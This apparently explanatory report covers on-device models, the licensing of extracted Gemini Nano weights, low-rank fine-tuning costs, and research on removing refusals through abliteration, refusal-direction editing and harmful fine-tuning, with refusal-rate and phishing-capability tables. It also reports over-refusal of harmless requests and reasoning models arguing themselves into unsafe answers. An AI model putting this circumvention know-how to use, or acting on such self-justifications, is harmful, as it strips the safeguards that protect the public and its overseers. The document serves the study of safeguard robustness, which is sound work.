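People who use the online copies of Gemini Nano have no open licence from Google. *GEMINI NANO EXTRACTED FROM CHROME CANARY VERSION 128.0.6557.0* includes the uploader's disclaimer of ownership and a link to Google's use policy for generative AI. A policy of that kind restricts what people do with a model but does not give them permission to copy the weights.

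Microsoft requires an app to have a package identity, which lets Windows recognise the app, before it can call Phi Silica. Meeting this requirement does not give the developer the right to redistribute the model's weights.

### Licence labels and copyright

lunahr's conversion of Gemini Nano carries the licence label "gemma", the name of the terms Google wrote for its open-weight Gemma models. The label may look like permission to use the file on those terms. But a licence is permission from whoever holds the rights, and lunahr had no rights in Google's weights to pass on. Google's permission to use Gemma does not extend to Gemini Nano just because the two models are related. A company that shipped the file would have no more permission than lunahr had, even if it sincerely believed the label.

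A genuine licence for published weights comes from the developer. Apple, for example, lets recipients of some of its research models pass on the weights if they include the licence and an attribution notice and label any modified versions as modified.

It is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights. The argument for protection is that people make creative choices when they select training data, design the architecture and decide which behaviour to reward. On this view, the weights result from those choices, much as a compiled program results from the code its authors wrote.

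The argument against copyright in model weights is that an optimisation procedure calculates the individual numbers, whereas copyright in the United States requires a human author and some creativity. Spending a lot of money on training is not enough, because the US Supreme Court rejected the idea that effort alone earns copyright in *Feist v. Rural* (1991). Comparing weights to a compiled program is also imperfect, because a compiler translates what a programmer wrote, while training finds patterns that no developer wrote down. The European Union separately protects investment in databases, but it is unclear whether a set of weights counts as a database.

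Whether copyright protects model weights matters most for people who never dealt with the vendor. If it does, Google can demand that a website remove a copy, and can sue someone who redistributes it even if that person never accepted Google's terms. If it doesn't, Google would have to rely more on contracts, which generally bind only the people who agreed to them. Someone who downloads Gemini Nano from a stranger's page may never have agreed to anything with Google about that file. Trade secret law might help, but it is difficult to argue that a file on millions of computers is secret.

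Copyright clearly protects program code, but whether it protects model weights is uncertain. Google can therefore more easily challenge the closed-source Chrome library that dejanseo posted than the weights posted with it.

### Enforcement and the case for reuse

The conversion by lunahr was still online about nine months after its upload. Google may not have noticed it, or may have thought it too minor to pursue. Neither would amount to permission, and Google could still object if a company built a product on the file.

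By early November 2026, seven months after apfel's release, Apple had not stopped the project. It had more than 6,500 stars on GitHub, the code-sharing site, by then, so it was not obscure. Apple's release of fm makes it harder to argue that command-line access to the model is harmful in itself.

The vendors have several reasons to limit reuse. They paid to develop the models, and a competitor that ships a copy benefits without paying for that work. They also want apps to keep the safeguards and to share the device's processor and battery fairly. Finally, they cannot update copies inside other companies' products.

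The developers base their case on ownership of the device. An early version of apfel's website complained that Apple had "locked" the model behind its assistant Siri, and told Mac owners, "It's your hardware - use it." This argument is persuasive for someone who sends prompts to the model on their own Mac, because Apple has already installed it, the owner pays for the electricity, and the official interface leaves Apple's safeguards in place. A local server gives other programs access to the model, potentially including an intruder's, but its owner can require a password-like token.

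Ownership of a computer is a much weaker argument for redistribution. Buying a book does not entitle the reader to print copies for others, and if copyright protects weights, the same is true of them. The argument also fails when a product uses the vendor's own computers. Daring Fireball's *TwoMillionKit* (2026) describes a package by Guilherme Rambo that uses fm to give Mac apps access to the larger model on Apple's servers. Apple limits this access to small developers with fewer than two million first-time downloads. Rambo's package avoids the limit, and Apple pays for the computing, but the package does not work for apps in the Mac App Store.

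## Fine-tuning a built-in model cheaply

apfel and Microlink use built-in models as the vendors trained them. A developer who wants different behaviour, such as answers in a company's house style, can fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training on examples of that behaviour. Each example pairs a prompt with a good answer. The training program checks how probable the model made each token of the answer, then adjusts the weights slightly to make those tokens more probable.

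Adjusting every weight takes far more memory than running the model. At 32-bit precision, each weight takes up 4 bytes, and a common training method stores three more numbers of the same size for each weight: the direction of the latest adjustment and two running averages of earlier ones. A model with 3 billion weights therefore needs 48 GB, not counting intermediate results.

### How low-rank adaptation works

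Low-rank adaptation avoids most of this cost by training only a small adapter. In full, the formula for one layer is:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

W is the layer's original weight matrix, and W′ is the matrix the model effectively uses with the adapter loaded. B and A are the two thin matrices that training adjusts. The rank, r, is the number of columns in B and the number of rows in A. The developer chooses the constant α before training to set the adapter's strength. Dividing α by r keeps the size of the change roughly steady if the developer tries a different rank.

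Suppose W has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, or about 4.2 million numbers. At rank 32, B is 2,048 by 32 and A is 32 by 2,048. Each holds 65,536 numbers, so training adjusts about 131,000, which is about 3% of the number in W.

The adapter's small size limits what it can do. Matrix A condenses the layer's 2,048 input values into 32, and matrix B expands those 32 into 2,048 output values. The adapter can therefore shift the layer's output in only 32 independent directions. This is often enough for a new format or tone, because the base model already has grammar and general knowledge, but teaching it a large body of new facts is harder.

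Training usually starts with B set to zero, so at first the adapter changes nothing. After training, the developer can keep the adapter as a separate file, as vendors of built-in models do, or add (α/r)BA to W permanently.

### Apple's adapter toolkit

Apple's toolkit for its 2025 on-device model is the best-documented case of outsiders training a built-in model. Apple (2025) offered it for teaching the model "entirely new skills" and set the adapter rank at 32. The download included the model's files and working training code. Developers needed a Mac with Apple silicon and at least 32 GB of memory, or a Linux machine with a GPU.

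Apple suggested 100 to 1,000 training examples for a basic task and at least 5,000 for a complex one. A finished adapter took up about 160 MB. Apple advised developers to keep adapters on a server, so that each device would download only the one it needed.

The company also advised developers to try better prompts first. An adapter made most sense when an app would otherwise need a long prompt of instructions and examples, which slows every answer and uses much of a 4,096-token context window.

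The toolkit's copy of the model was much larger than the one on people's phones. In the forum thread *Insufficient memory for Foundational Model Adapter Training*, a developer gave its size as 12.7 GB, which is consistent with about 3.2 billion weights at 4 bytes each. On devices, Apple compresses most of the weights to 2 bits, so the same number of weights would take up roughly 1 GB. As with the Gemini Nano conversions, the larger file size does not show whether the toolkit's weights were more precise than the ones on devices, but the file was in a form that PyTorch could train.

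A developer's guide, *Training Custom Adapters*, describes training a small adapter on the toolkit's sample data, a set of short children's plays in which tags mark the scenes, characters and dialogue. When asked for a script about a friendly robot, the base model wrote an ordinary screenplay with asterisks around the stage directions. After training for two passes through the data, the model used the tags from the sample plays.

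Judging by the training records, the adapter seems to have learned most of this in the first pass. Loss, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to the correct tokens, fell from 0.751 in the first pass to 0.283 in the second on the training plays, but only from 0.604 to 0.571 on plays that the program had held back from training. When the writer repeated the experiment on another computer, loss on the held-back plays did not improve at all in the second pass. The second pass mostly fitted the adapter more closely to plays it had already trained on.

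Each of these adapters, like Google's for Gemini Nano, worked with only one version of the base model. Training adjusts B and A to correct the output of one particular W, and the same correction can be useless or harmful when added to different weights. Apple's software therefore checked the version and returned an error if it did not match.

Apple ended support for developers' adapters with its version 27 systems and gave no reason in *Adapter Training Toolkit* or on the toolkit's page. Apple still uses adapters itself, and its June 2026 overview describes some for photo-editing features that use its image model in the cloud.

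Developers who downloaded the toolkit can still technically run and train their copy of the 2025 model, although Apple's terms apply. New adapters work in apps only on devices that still run the version 26 operating systems.

### How long training takes

A rough calculation shows why this kind of training is cheap. Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 billion weights on 1,000 examples of 500 tokens each, going through them five times, for a total of 2.5 million tokens.

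To process one token, the program performs about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards from the error takes about two more. Full fine-tuning would need another two to calculate an adjustment for every weight, but low-rank adaptation skips these for the frozen weights. The total is therefore about four operations per weight per token:

4 × 3 billion weights × 2.5 million tokens = 3 × 10^16 operations

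At an effective speed of 4 × 10^13 operations per second, the job takes 750 seconds, or roughly 12 minutes. That speed is a modest assumption, since Nvidia's A100, a data-centre graphics processor from 2020, can in theory do about eight times as many 16-bit operations per second. If renting an A100 costs $2 an hour, the run costs about 40 cents.

The estimate leaves out loading the model, testing the adapter and the small amount of arithmetic in the adapter itself. It also assumes 16-bit arithmetic. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, an A100 can do at most about 2 × 10^13 operations per second, and the job would take at least 25 minutes. That could matter for Apple's model, because a developer in the forum thread who switched the toolkit to a 16-bit format got only the syllable "Vac", repeated.

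Reported times vary widely with the hardware:

| Job | Hardware | Examples | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate above | Graphics processor at 4 × 10^13 operations per second | 1,000, five passes | 12 minutes |
| Apple's sample plays | M5 MacBook Pro, 32 GB | 84, two passes | 23 minutes |
| Apple's sample plays | M4 MacBook Air, 24 GB | 84, two passes | 70 minutes |
| Typical Phi Silica adapter | A100 in Microsoft's cloud | At least a few thousand advised | 45–60 minutes |

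The two MacBook times come from the logs in *Training Custom Adapters*, whose text gives several different totals for the Air. Both runs were much slower than the estimate, given how small the dataset was. The M5 took about 8 seconds per play in each pass, and the Air about 25. At those rates, five passes over 1,000 examples of similar length would take 11 hours on the M5 and 35 hours on the Air. A patient developer could still train a useful adapter on a laptop, but renting a faster chip would save a lot of time.

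Much of the Air's slowness came from a shortage of memory. Training needed 25 to 27 GB at its peak, so the computer kept moving data between its 24 GB of memory and its much slower storage. In the forum thread, one developer with an 18 GB MacBook Pro ran out of memory while generating a short sample text, before any training. Another measured 40 GB in use after one pass through the data and suspected a fault in Apple's code. Some gave up on their own computers and rented an A100 or its successor, the H100.

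Processor time is often the smallest part of the cost. Someone also has to collect or write the examples, try different settings and check whether the adapter improves the answers. Ten trial runs like the one in the estimate would cost about $4 at the assumed price, less than an hour of a developer's time.

### Adapters for Phi Silica

Microsoft introduced adapters for Phi Silica in 2025. Developers supply example conversations and start a training job in Microsoft's cloud, then download the finished adapter for their app. Microsoft's *LoRA Fine-Tuning for Phi Silica* recommends at least a few thousand examples.

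Microsoft (2025) gives the fullest account of a working adapter, built for its Learning Zone app, which turns teaching materials into quizzes for the Kahoot! learning platform. The company had GPT-4o, a much larger cloud model, write about 13,000 quiz questions, then trained the adapter on 10,000 of them and kept the rest for testing. A small model can thus learn a narrow skill from a larger one without anyone writing thousands of examples by hand.

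The app automatically rejects questions that break its rules, for instance by exceeding a length limit. The adapter cut the rejection rate by 75%, which is good evidence of an improvement because the checks don't depend on taste.

The effect on the quality of the questions is less certain. In a blind comparison of 2,350 pairs of questions, people tended to prefer the adapted model's. Microsoft describes this as a 4.6-fold improvement but does not explain how it calculated the figure. A panel of AI judges found a smaller difference: it chose the adapted model's question in 22.5% of cases and the original model's in 14.5%.

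Even after training on 10,000 examples, the adapter did not always produce the exact data format the app needed. Microsoft fixed this by also describing the format in the prompt, which was still shorter than the one the original model had required.

Microsoft promises in its announcement that fine-tuning will improve performance on a chosen task "without affecting model's overall abilities", but warns in its documentation that a model fine-tuned only on text about sports may struggle with other topics. The app can restore the old behaviour by unloading the adapter. But while the adapter is loaded, it affects every answer and may weaken the model's refusals as well as its general knowledge.

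### Why an extracted copy is harder to train

Nobody appears to have published a fine-tuned version of the Gemini Nano weights copied from Chrome, though someone may have made one privately.

Two of those uploads could easily be mistaken for the products of outside training. The adapter that wave-on-discord posted comes with configuration files of the kind Chrome uses, so it is almost certainly Google's own work. Fine-tuning normally leaves the number of weights unchanged, so the extra size of QuietImpostor's "Gemmafied" conversion suggests that the model was rearranged rather than trained.

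Google's summary adapter shows that low-rank adaptation works well on Gemini Nano. Outsiders with a copy of the weights have the same base model but lack Google's training software.

The missing software is the biggest obstacle. To train a model, a program has to reproduce every step of its calculation and then work backwards through those steps. The people who tried to load the converted copies didn't even have code to run them, and QuietImpostor's second conversion doesn't include training code.

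Rebuilding that code from the weights alone would involve a lot of guesswork, because small models often have unusual designs. For example, according to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), the last three-eighths of the layers in Apple's 2025 model reuse keys and values from earlier layers instead of computing their own. Keys and values are the intermediate results that a model uses to look back at earlier text. A standard program would look for the missing weights and stop with an error. Subtler mistakes might only make the answers worse, and an adapter trained on such a faulty reconstruction would partly learn to compensate for the faults.

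Reconstruction has proved difficult even for an open model. In *gemma-3n-E2B-prototype-pytorch*, h4shy converted Gemma 3n from its on-device format before Google's version for standard research software was available. The result lacked the parts that process images and contained some placeholder values, and h4shy warned that it was unlikely to run.

Low-rank adaptation can fine-tune a model whose weights are stored at 4 bits, because it leaves those weights unchanged and only B and A need high precision. Full fine-tuning makes changes too small for 4-bit weights to record. Microsoft trained its quiz adapter on the quantized version of Phi Silica, and Apple trained adapters on its own compressed model to recover some of the quality lost in compression.

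Precision becomes a problem again if the developer merges the adapter into the weights, because rounding the merged weights back to 4 bits can erase much of what the adapter learned. The developer can instead keep the adapter separate, but then needs a program that can apply it to the copied model.

An extracted copy does have one advantage: because the vendor cannot update it, an adapter trained for it never stops matching the base model.

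If someone wrote accurate code for Gemini Nano, training an adapter for the copied weights should cost about as much as in the estimate above, since the model has 3.25 billion parameters. This is still a prediction, because the demonstrated cases, on Apple's model and Phi Silica, all relied on files or services that the vendor supplied for training adapters.

Most developers would find it easier to fine-tune an open Gemma model than an extracted one. Google publishes guides to training Gemma models, and its *Own your AI* promises results in "minutes, not hours" for a version with 270 million parameters. For Gemma 4, Google also documents how to convert fine-tuned weights into its on-device format. Extracted copies require the opposite conversion, for which Google provides no tool. Gemini Nano 4 is built on Gemma 4, so a developer can start from a close relative of the newest built-in model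 without extracting anything.

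## Removing refusals from small models

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals by accident, and some people weaken them on purpose. This is usually called "removing the safety", which can mean extracting the model without its safety filter, weakening the refusal behaviour in the weights, or adding harmful knowledge the model never had.

### Filters, refusals and knowledge

Someone who copies only a model's weights leaves any separate safety filter behind, such as the one Microsoft builds into the Windows interface for Phi Silica.

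Apple spreads its safeguards over more places. According to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, Apple may add particular words to an "overrides list" so that, for instance, a slur in a prompt triggers a warning. It also includes safety training in the adapters for individual features. A person with only the base weights would have neither the list nor the adapters.

Weakening a model's refusal behaviour makes it answer requests it used to decline, but doesn't teach it anything new. Suppose a developer trains a small model to decline all questions about chess. Someone removes this refusal and asks for the best reply to an unusual opening. If the model's training text covered chess openings well, the answer may be good. If it didn't, the refusal had been hiding that the model could not play, and the model will probably still list moves with confidence, a few of which may be illegal.

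A model may lose knowledge it does have when its refusals are removed. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compares methods of abliteration, which means editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing, on ten open-weight models. It cites an experiment on models that had learned to refuse harmless subjects, in which getting round the refusals cut accuracy by up to 92%.

*Willing but Unable* (2026) measures willingness and ability separately in code models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The smallest model refused at most 7% of requests to begin with, so removing its refusals changed almost nothing. Once none of the models refused, the smallest did worse than the larger ones.

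However, *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark based on US criminal law, found that when the small model Gemma 2B complied with a harmful request, its answers could be as specific as those of larger models. A specific answer can still be wrong, but this finding is a reason not to assume that every small model is harmless without its refusals.

Adding knowledge the model lacks is a separate task from removing its refusals. Someone has to find reliable text on the subject, then train the model on it or put it in the prompt.

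### How well small models refuse before any change

Most small chat models refuse plainly worded harmful requests. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) tested six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Without extended reasoning, five refused at least 96% of such requests, but DeepSeek-7B-Chat refused only 57.3%. Two of the models could also reason at length before answering, and both refused less often when they did. The refusal rate of one, Pangu-Embedded-7B, fell from 99.6% to 86.2%.

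Models can refuse much less often when a request is worded persuasively or is not in English. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) tested models with persuasive harmful requests in Indian languages, and Gemma 3 4B clearly refused fewer than one in ten. *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (2025) found that two small code models refused about half of requests for malicious software. When they did not refuse, their output was often unrelated to the request.

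| Unmodified model | Type of harmful request | Refused | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Direct | 98.3% | *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* |
| Qwen3-8B | Persuasive, in Indian languages | 13.9% | *IndicSafeEval* |
| Gemma 3 4B | Persuasive, in Indian languages | 9.3% | *IndicSafeEval* |
| Gemma 2B | Disguised in various ways | 62.9–92.4% | *LJ-Bench* |
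| Qwen2.5-7B | Direct | 96.5% | *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mixed, including malicious code | 72.1% | Young |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Mixed, including malicious code | 88.5% | Young |
| StarCoder2-3B | Malicious code | 50.0% | *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* |

A refusal rate is hard to interpret without a description of the test. Qwen2.5-7B refused 96.5% of requests in one study and 72.1% in another, which used different requests and a different automatic judge. The gap between two models can also depend on the type of request. In Young's tests, the newer Qwen3.5-4B had a refusal rate 43 percentage points higher than Qwen2.5-7B's on malicious-code requests, but only 9.5 points higher on the others.

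A single refusal is also weak evidence that a model will refuse the same request again. Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) estimates the probability of a prompt's possible continuations instead of judging one answer, and finds that a model can refuse in the sampled answer and still have a substantial chance of producing a harmful one. For example, if a model refuses a request 95% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one non-refusal in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

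### Safety lost through fine-tuning

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed that a small amount of training can undo refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune without giving them the weights. They tested both with 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the table gives the share that scored 5.

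| Training examples | Llama-2-7B-Chat, before → after | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful | 0.3% → 50.0% | 1.8% → 88.8% |
| 100 harmful | 0.3% → 80.0% | 1.8% → 91.8% |
| Ordinary instructions, first collection | 0.3% → 16.1% | 5.5% → 31.8% |
| Ordinary instructions, second collection | 0.6% → 12.1% | 4.5% → 23.9% |
| Ordinary questions about images | 0% → 18.8% | Not tested |

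Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. The models also became more willing to answer harmful requests unlike those in training, so the examples did not need to cover every subject.

The results for ordinary data matter more to honest developers because they show that someone who only wants a more useful assistant can weaken its refusals without noticing. Qi and colleagues suggest that training on new material may overwrite some of what the model learned in safety training, or that examples that always reward helpfulness may conflict with its tendency to refuse.

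The loss was uneven, and malware and fraud were among the categories that ordinary fine-tuning consistently affected most. Phi Silica's filter does not name either as a category. A similar loss in adapted versions of Phi Silica is only a plausible risk, because the main experiments on Llama adjusted all of its weights instead of training a small adapter.

Later work found the same kind of accidental damage in reasoning models. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that training these models on harmless mathematics or coding problems can weaken their refusals. In its reasoning, the model sometimes writes an argument for complying with a harmful request, then gives an unsafe answer.

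### Why refusals are fragile

Developers use far less data to train refusals than to teach a model language and facts. Safety training seems to have more effect on when a model uses an ability than on whether it has that ability. Young cites a study in which training a model to be less toxic left its capacity for toxic text in place and taught the model to bypass it.

The weights most important for refusals may also be few and fairly separate from the ones that make a model useful. Young cites an estimate that these refusal weights make up about 3% of all parameters. If so, someone can change the refusals without damaging much else.

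Another weakness is that refusal can depend heavily on the first few tokens of an answer. A model predicts each token from the text before it, so an answer that opens with an apology usually continues as a refusal, but a different opening may change the rest. Some researchers have therefore called for safety training that also affects later parts of an answer.

### One direction, and several

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, including Gemma 2B and 7B. In each model, they found that refusals largely depended on one "direction". As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers for each token. A direction is a particular pattern across such a list, and it can be strong, weak or absent.

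When researchers erased the pattern, the models answered many harmful requests they had previously refused. Strengthening it made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga and warned that yoga could be dangerous.

A permanent change to the weights had the same effect as erasing the pattern while the model ran. On a test of 159 harmful requests, the change raised the share that drew a harmful answer from 7.0% to 79.2% for Qwen 7B. For Llama-2 7B, the share rose from zero to 22.6% with the model's default instructions, which include safety guidance, but to 79.9% without them. The researchers estimated that the computing for a 70-billion-parameter model would cost less than $5.

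Arditi and colleagues cautioned that the direction might represent harm or danger rather than refusal, or might not match any simple human concept. They also warned that the finding might not hold for other models.

Later work supports the practical result but complicates the explanation. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 sets of requests that a model might decline, including harmful requests, incomplete questions and questions that treat the model as a person. In the three models tested, which had about 7 to 9 billion parameters, the sets corresponded to different directions in the models' activations, yet strengthening almost any of these directions made the models refuse more requests of every kind. The choice of direction mainly affected how the models refused, for example with a moral objection or a short expression of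 confusion.

Removing the direction for safety refusals left many other refusals in place, especially of incomplete or impossible requests. But the different kinds of refusal also shared a large component, and removing it made the three models stop refusing 69.5% to 87.1% of the harmful requests they had originally refused. The idea that refusal depends on "one direction" therefore describes fairly well how easily refusals can be weakened, though it oversimplifies how they work.

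*Minionese* (2026) summarises two studies of refusal from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that could control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, so a model that no longer refuses may still represent a request as harmful.

Results also vary with the model and the technique. Young tried five techniques on two small models and measured how many of 972 harmful requests they still refused:

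| Model | Before the edit | After the most effective technique | After the least effective technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 4.7% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.5% | 18.0% | 73.8% |

These refusal rates depend partly on chance. They changed by a median of 9.4 percentage points, and by as much as 25.2, when Young repeated the ten edits with a different random starting point. The newer model is also the smaller one, so comparing the two doesn't show whether age or size made its refusals harder to remove.

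A determined person might remove more refusals than Young did in his study, because he limited the number of attempts for each technique and how far the model could drift from the original. Other people's edited copies of two larger models refused much less often than his, 1.4% against 14.0% in one case.

*Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026) found some models whose refusals barely changed at any strength of editing. In one experiment, editing that targeted cybersecurity refusals cut them from 100% to 7%, but the model still refused 44% of requests that would violate someone's privacy. An edited model may therefore still refuse requests in areas its editor did not target.

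### What removal costs

The loss in general ability is usually small. Among the 42 edited models in Young's main comparison, the average score on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and following instructions changed by −4.2 to +0.9 percentage points. In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, the largest fall on MMLU, a common multiple-choice test of knowledge, was 2.8 points, and most models' scores changed by 0.6 points or less.

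For comparison, Apple accepted a 3.4-point drop in its 2025 on-device model's MMLU score, from 67.8% to 64.4%, when it compressed the model to fit on phones. Editing a small model may therefore reduce its accuracy no more than the vendor's compression did.

Arditi and colleagues found one consistent exception in TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, where scores fell after the edit. Gemma 7B's score dropped from 47.1% to 44.7%, although its general knowledge score barely changed. Some TruthfulQA questions are about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which an unedited model might have declined to discuss or discussed cautiously.

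Removing refusals more thoroughly can seriously damage a model's abilities. When Young adjusted one technique to suit the architecture of Gemma 4 31B, the model's refusal rate fell 19.9 points further than with the unadjusted technique. But its average ability score was 21.4 points below the original model's, and its score on one coding test fell by 53 points.

Standard tests can also miss changes in behaviour that have nothing to do with refusals. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) asked two models and their edited versions to predict whether Polish shares would rise or fall. The original models never refused this task, but across 21,600 decisions the edited versions predicted a rise more often than the originals did, by 12.2 percentage points for a Gemma model and 7.4 for a Qwen model.

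The edited models also used fewer words of doubt when criticising their own decisions. Stated confidence fell very slightly in Gemma and rose clearly in Qwen. None of the models could predict the market. These models had 26 and 30 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in a small built-in model is unknown.

Fafuła also found that packaging can change how an edited copy behaves. The Gemma copy came with outdated instructions for formatting a conversation, which garbled part of every prompt. He discarded those results and reran the model with the original formatting. Tests of extracted copies that lack the vendor's conversation format can be misleading for the same reason.

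Removing refusals also has a legitimate benefit, because models sometimes decline harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Young tested 42 edited models on 350 harmless requests, and 41 of them refused significantly less often than before editing. A novelist or security researcher might want such a model for ordinary work.

In Young's comparison of the larger models, an automatic classifier judged about three-quarters of the edited models' non-refusals to be harmful. The rest may have been evasive, incomplete or harmless. Neither this classifier nor the one that counted refusals has been checked against human judgements of edited models' answers, so the refusal and harm rates are approximate.

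### Evidence about extracted models

There is no established case of anyone removing the refusals from an extracted built-in model. This is weak evidence that nobody has done it, because a person could edit a model privately. Still, the published experiments relied on software that could run the models and either expose their internal activity or train them, and the people who converted Gemini Nano's weights in 2024 had no such software for their copies.

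Apple's 2025 model was technically more accessible, because the adapter toolkit included a copy that developers could train. An adapter for an ordinary task might have weakened its refusals by accident. The size of such a change would be hard to judge from the companies' own publications, because Microsoft has released no evaluation results for Phi Silica and Apple's report describes its safety tests without giving refusal rates.

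Results from Gemma and Phi models are the nearest substitute for tests on extracted models, but a vendor can start from the same architecture, or even the same weights, and add different safety training. Compression and task-specific adapters may also change refusals.

Young's results show that a technique's effect on one model may not predict its effect on a closely related one. Before editing, OLMo-2-32B and its successor Olmo-3.1-32B, both from the Allen Institute for AI, refused 83.2% and 84.1% of harmful requests. After the same technique was applied to both, the older model refused 3.6% and the newer one 65.0%. A different technique brought both below 14%.

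A skilled person with a working, editable copy of a built-in model could therefore probably weaken its refusals considerably, based on the evidence from open models. That evidence is not enough to predict how far the refusal rate would fall or how much accuracy the model would lose.

### Attempts to make safeguards last

Developers can try to make refusals harder to remove. One way is to expose a model during training to the kind of internal change that normally disables its refusals, so that it learns to refuse anyway. In a study that Young cites, this cut the success rate of such an attack on Llama-3-8B from 53% to 10%. In another study, training models to give longer refusals spread the refusal signal over more tokens. Editing these models then reduced their refusals by at most 10%, compared with 70–80% for ordinary models.

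The main objection to these defences is that they often work only against the attacks their designers expected. Young cites a test of defences against harmful fine-tuning on Llama-3.1-8B. When an attacker edited the weights directly and kept the best of 96 attempts, the attack still succeeded 79–98% of the time, compared with 99% on the undefended model. Small changes to an attack can also overturn a claim that a defence is durable. Vendors cannot update extracted copies, so a defence also has to withstand attacks invented after the model's release.

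Another kind of defence is meant to make a model's answers useless after someone removes its refusals. Young describes one such method, which makes an edited model answer most hazardous requests with false information. This could thwart an attacker who cannot check the answers, but it could also mislead a legitimate researcher who edited the model to avoid mistaken refusals. False instructions about a dangerous process may also be dangerous in themselves.

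Protecting refusals from accidental damage is easier. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary instructions, the share of answers with the worst harmfulness score rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Mixing in examples of proper refusals limited it to about 20–22%. Microsoft trains Phi Silica adapters in its own cloud, so it could add such examples to every training job, but someone training a private copy could leave them out.

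Filtering the training data aims to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that removing its refusals cannot reveal that knowledge. Apple already excludes "unsafe material" from its training data, but does not say whether this covers technical knowledge that could help someone cause harm.

There is some evidence that safety measures early in training help small models resist refusal removal. Young cites a study of a 1.7-billion-parameter model in which the version with the most complete set of these measures resisted best. The study covers only one small model, so the result may not generalize, and a model that resists editing may still have dangerous knowledge.

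Qi and colleagues consider stricter selection of training data promising but expensive, and doubt that it can prevent misuse completely. A model may combine harmless facts into a harmful answer that was not in its training data. Strict filtering may also remove knowledge that honest users need, since facts about software flaws help both attackers and the people who fix those flaws. Anyone with the weights can also restore some of the missing knowledge by training the model further or pasting a document into the prompt.

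Filtering should work best against misuse that depends on specialised facts. It can do little to stop a model from writing a fraudulent email that asks someone to pay an invoice, because a model that can write an ordinary business email can also write a fraudulent one.

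## How well small built-in models perform harmful tasks

A model that answers a harmful request may still answer it badly. Capability means measured success at a task, such as the share of attempts that give a correct or usable result. Willingness means how often the model tries. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measure the two separately, then multiply them to estimate how dangerous a model's answers could be:

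effective dangerous capability = share of requests answered × accuracy

Suppose a small model answers 95% of dangerous requests and has the right knowledge for 55% of them, so it scores about 0.52. A large model that has the right knowledge for 85% but answers only 5% scores about 0.04. The large model looks much safer only because it refuses, and it would be the more dangerous of the two if its refusals were removed.

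Harmful tasks also differ in the abilities they require. Writing a deceptive message requires fluent language, sorting stolen files requires careful reading, supplying technical knowledge requires getting facts right, and operating a computer requires a long series of sensible decisions. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives scores on harmless tests of similar abilities. Google based Gemini Nano 4 on the two smallest Gemma 4 models, E2B and E4B.

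| Harmless test | E2B (2.3 billion) | E4B (4.5 billion) | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following simple instructions (IFEval) | 94.6% | 96.7% | 98.9% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 43.4% | 58.6% | 84.3% |
| Serving simulated shop customers with software tools (Tau2 retail) | 34.6% | 67.1% | 86.4% |
| Hard command-line tasks (Terminal Bench Hard) | 3% | 8% | 36% |

E2B follows simple instructions almost as well as a model 13 times its size, but it completes only a twelfth as many hard command-line tasks. A single capability rating for a small model would hide this difference.

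### Writing deceptive messages

Phishing is fraud in which a message appears to come from a trusted sender and asks for a password, money or personal details. In *GuardPhish*, Mishra, Varshney and Sahithi (2026) gave eight open-weight models 800 requests for phishing material, split equally among emails, text messages, phone scripts and web pages. They recorded how often each model gave a substantive answer and how often that answer was ready to use.

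Four of the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, about twice as many as the larger Gemini Nano variant in Chrome. In the table, the first figure is the share of requests answered, and the second is the share that led to usable material.

| Model | Emails | Text messages | Phone scripts | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% / 4% | 33.5% / 33.5% | 19.5% / 19.5% | 5% / 2.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79.5% / 79.5% | 63.5% / 61.5% | 92% / 87.5% | 90.5% / 64.5% |
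| OLMo 2 7B | 62% / 59.5% | 49.5% / 48.5% | 48.5% / 48.5% | 60.5% / 53% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 60% / 26.5% | 48.5% / 37% | 52% / 36% | 53.5% / 13% |

The paper describes the second figure as a share of the answers, but the numbers fit a share of all 200 requests. All of them are multiples of half a percentage point, and none is higher than the share of requests answered.

Llama scored low mainly because it rarely answered, so its scores are a poor measure of its skill. It wrote only eight emails, and all eight counted as usable. DeepSeek-R1 answered 60% of the email requests, but fewer than half of those answers were usable. Web pages were harder for most of the models, probably because a page needs working code as well as persuasive text. About 71% of Qwen's web pages were usable, compared with all of its emails.

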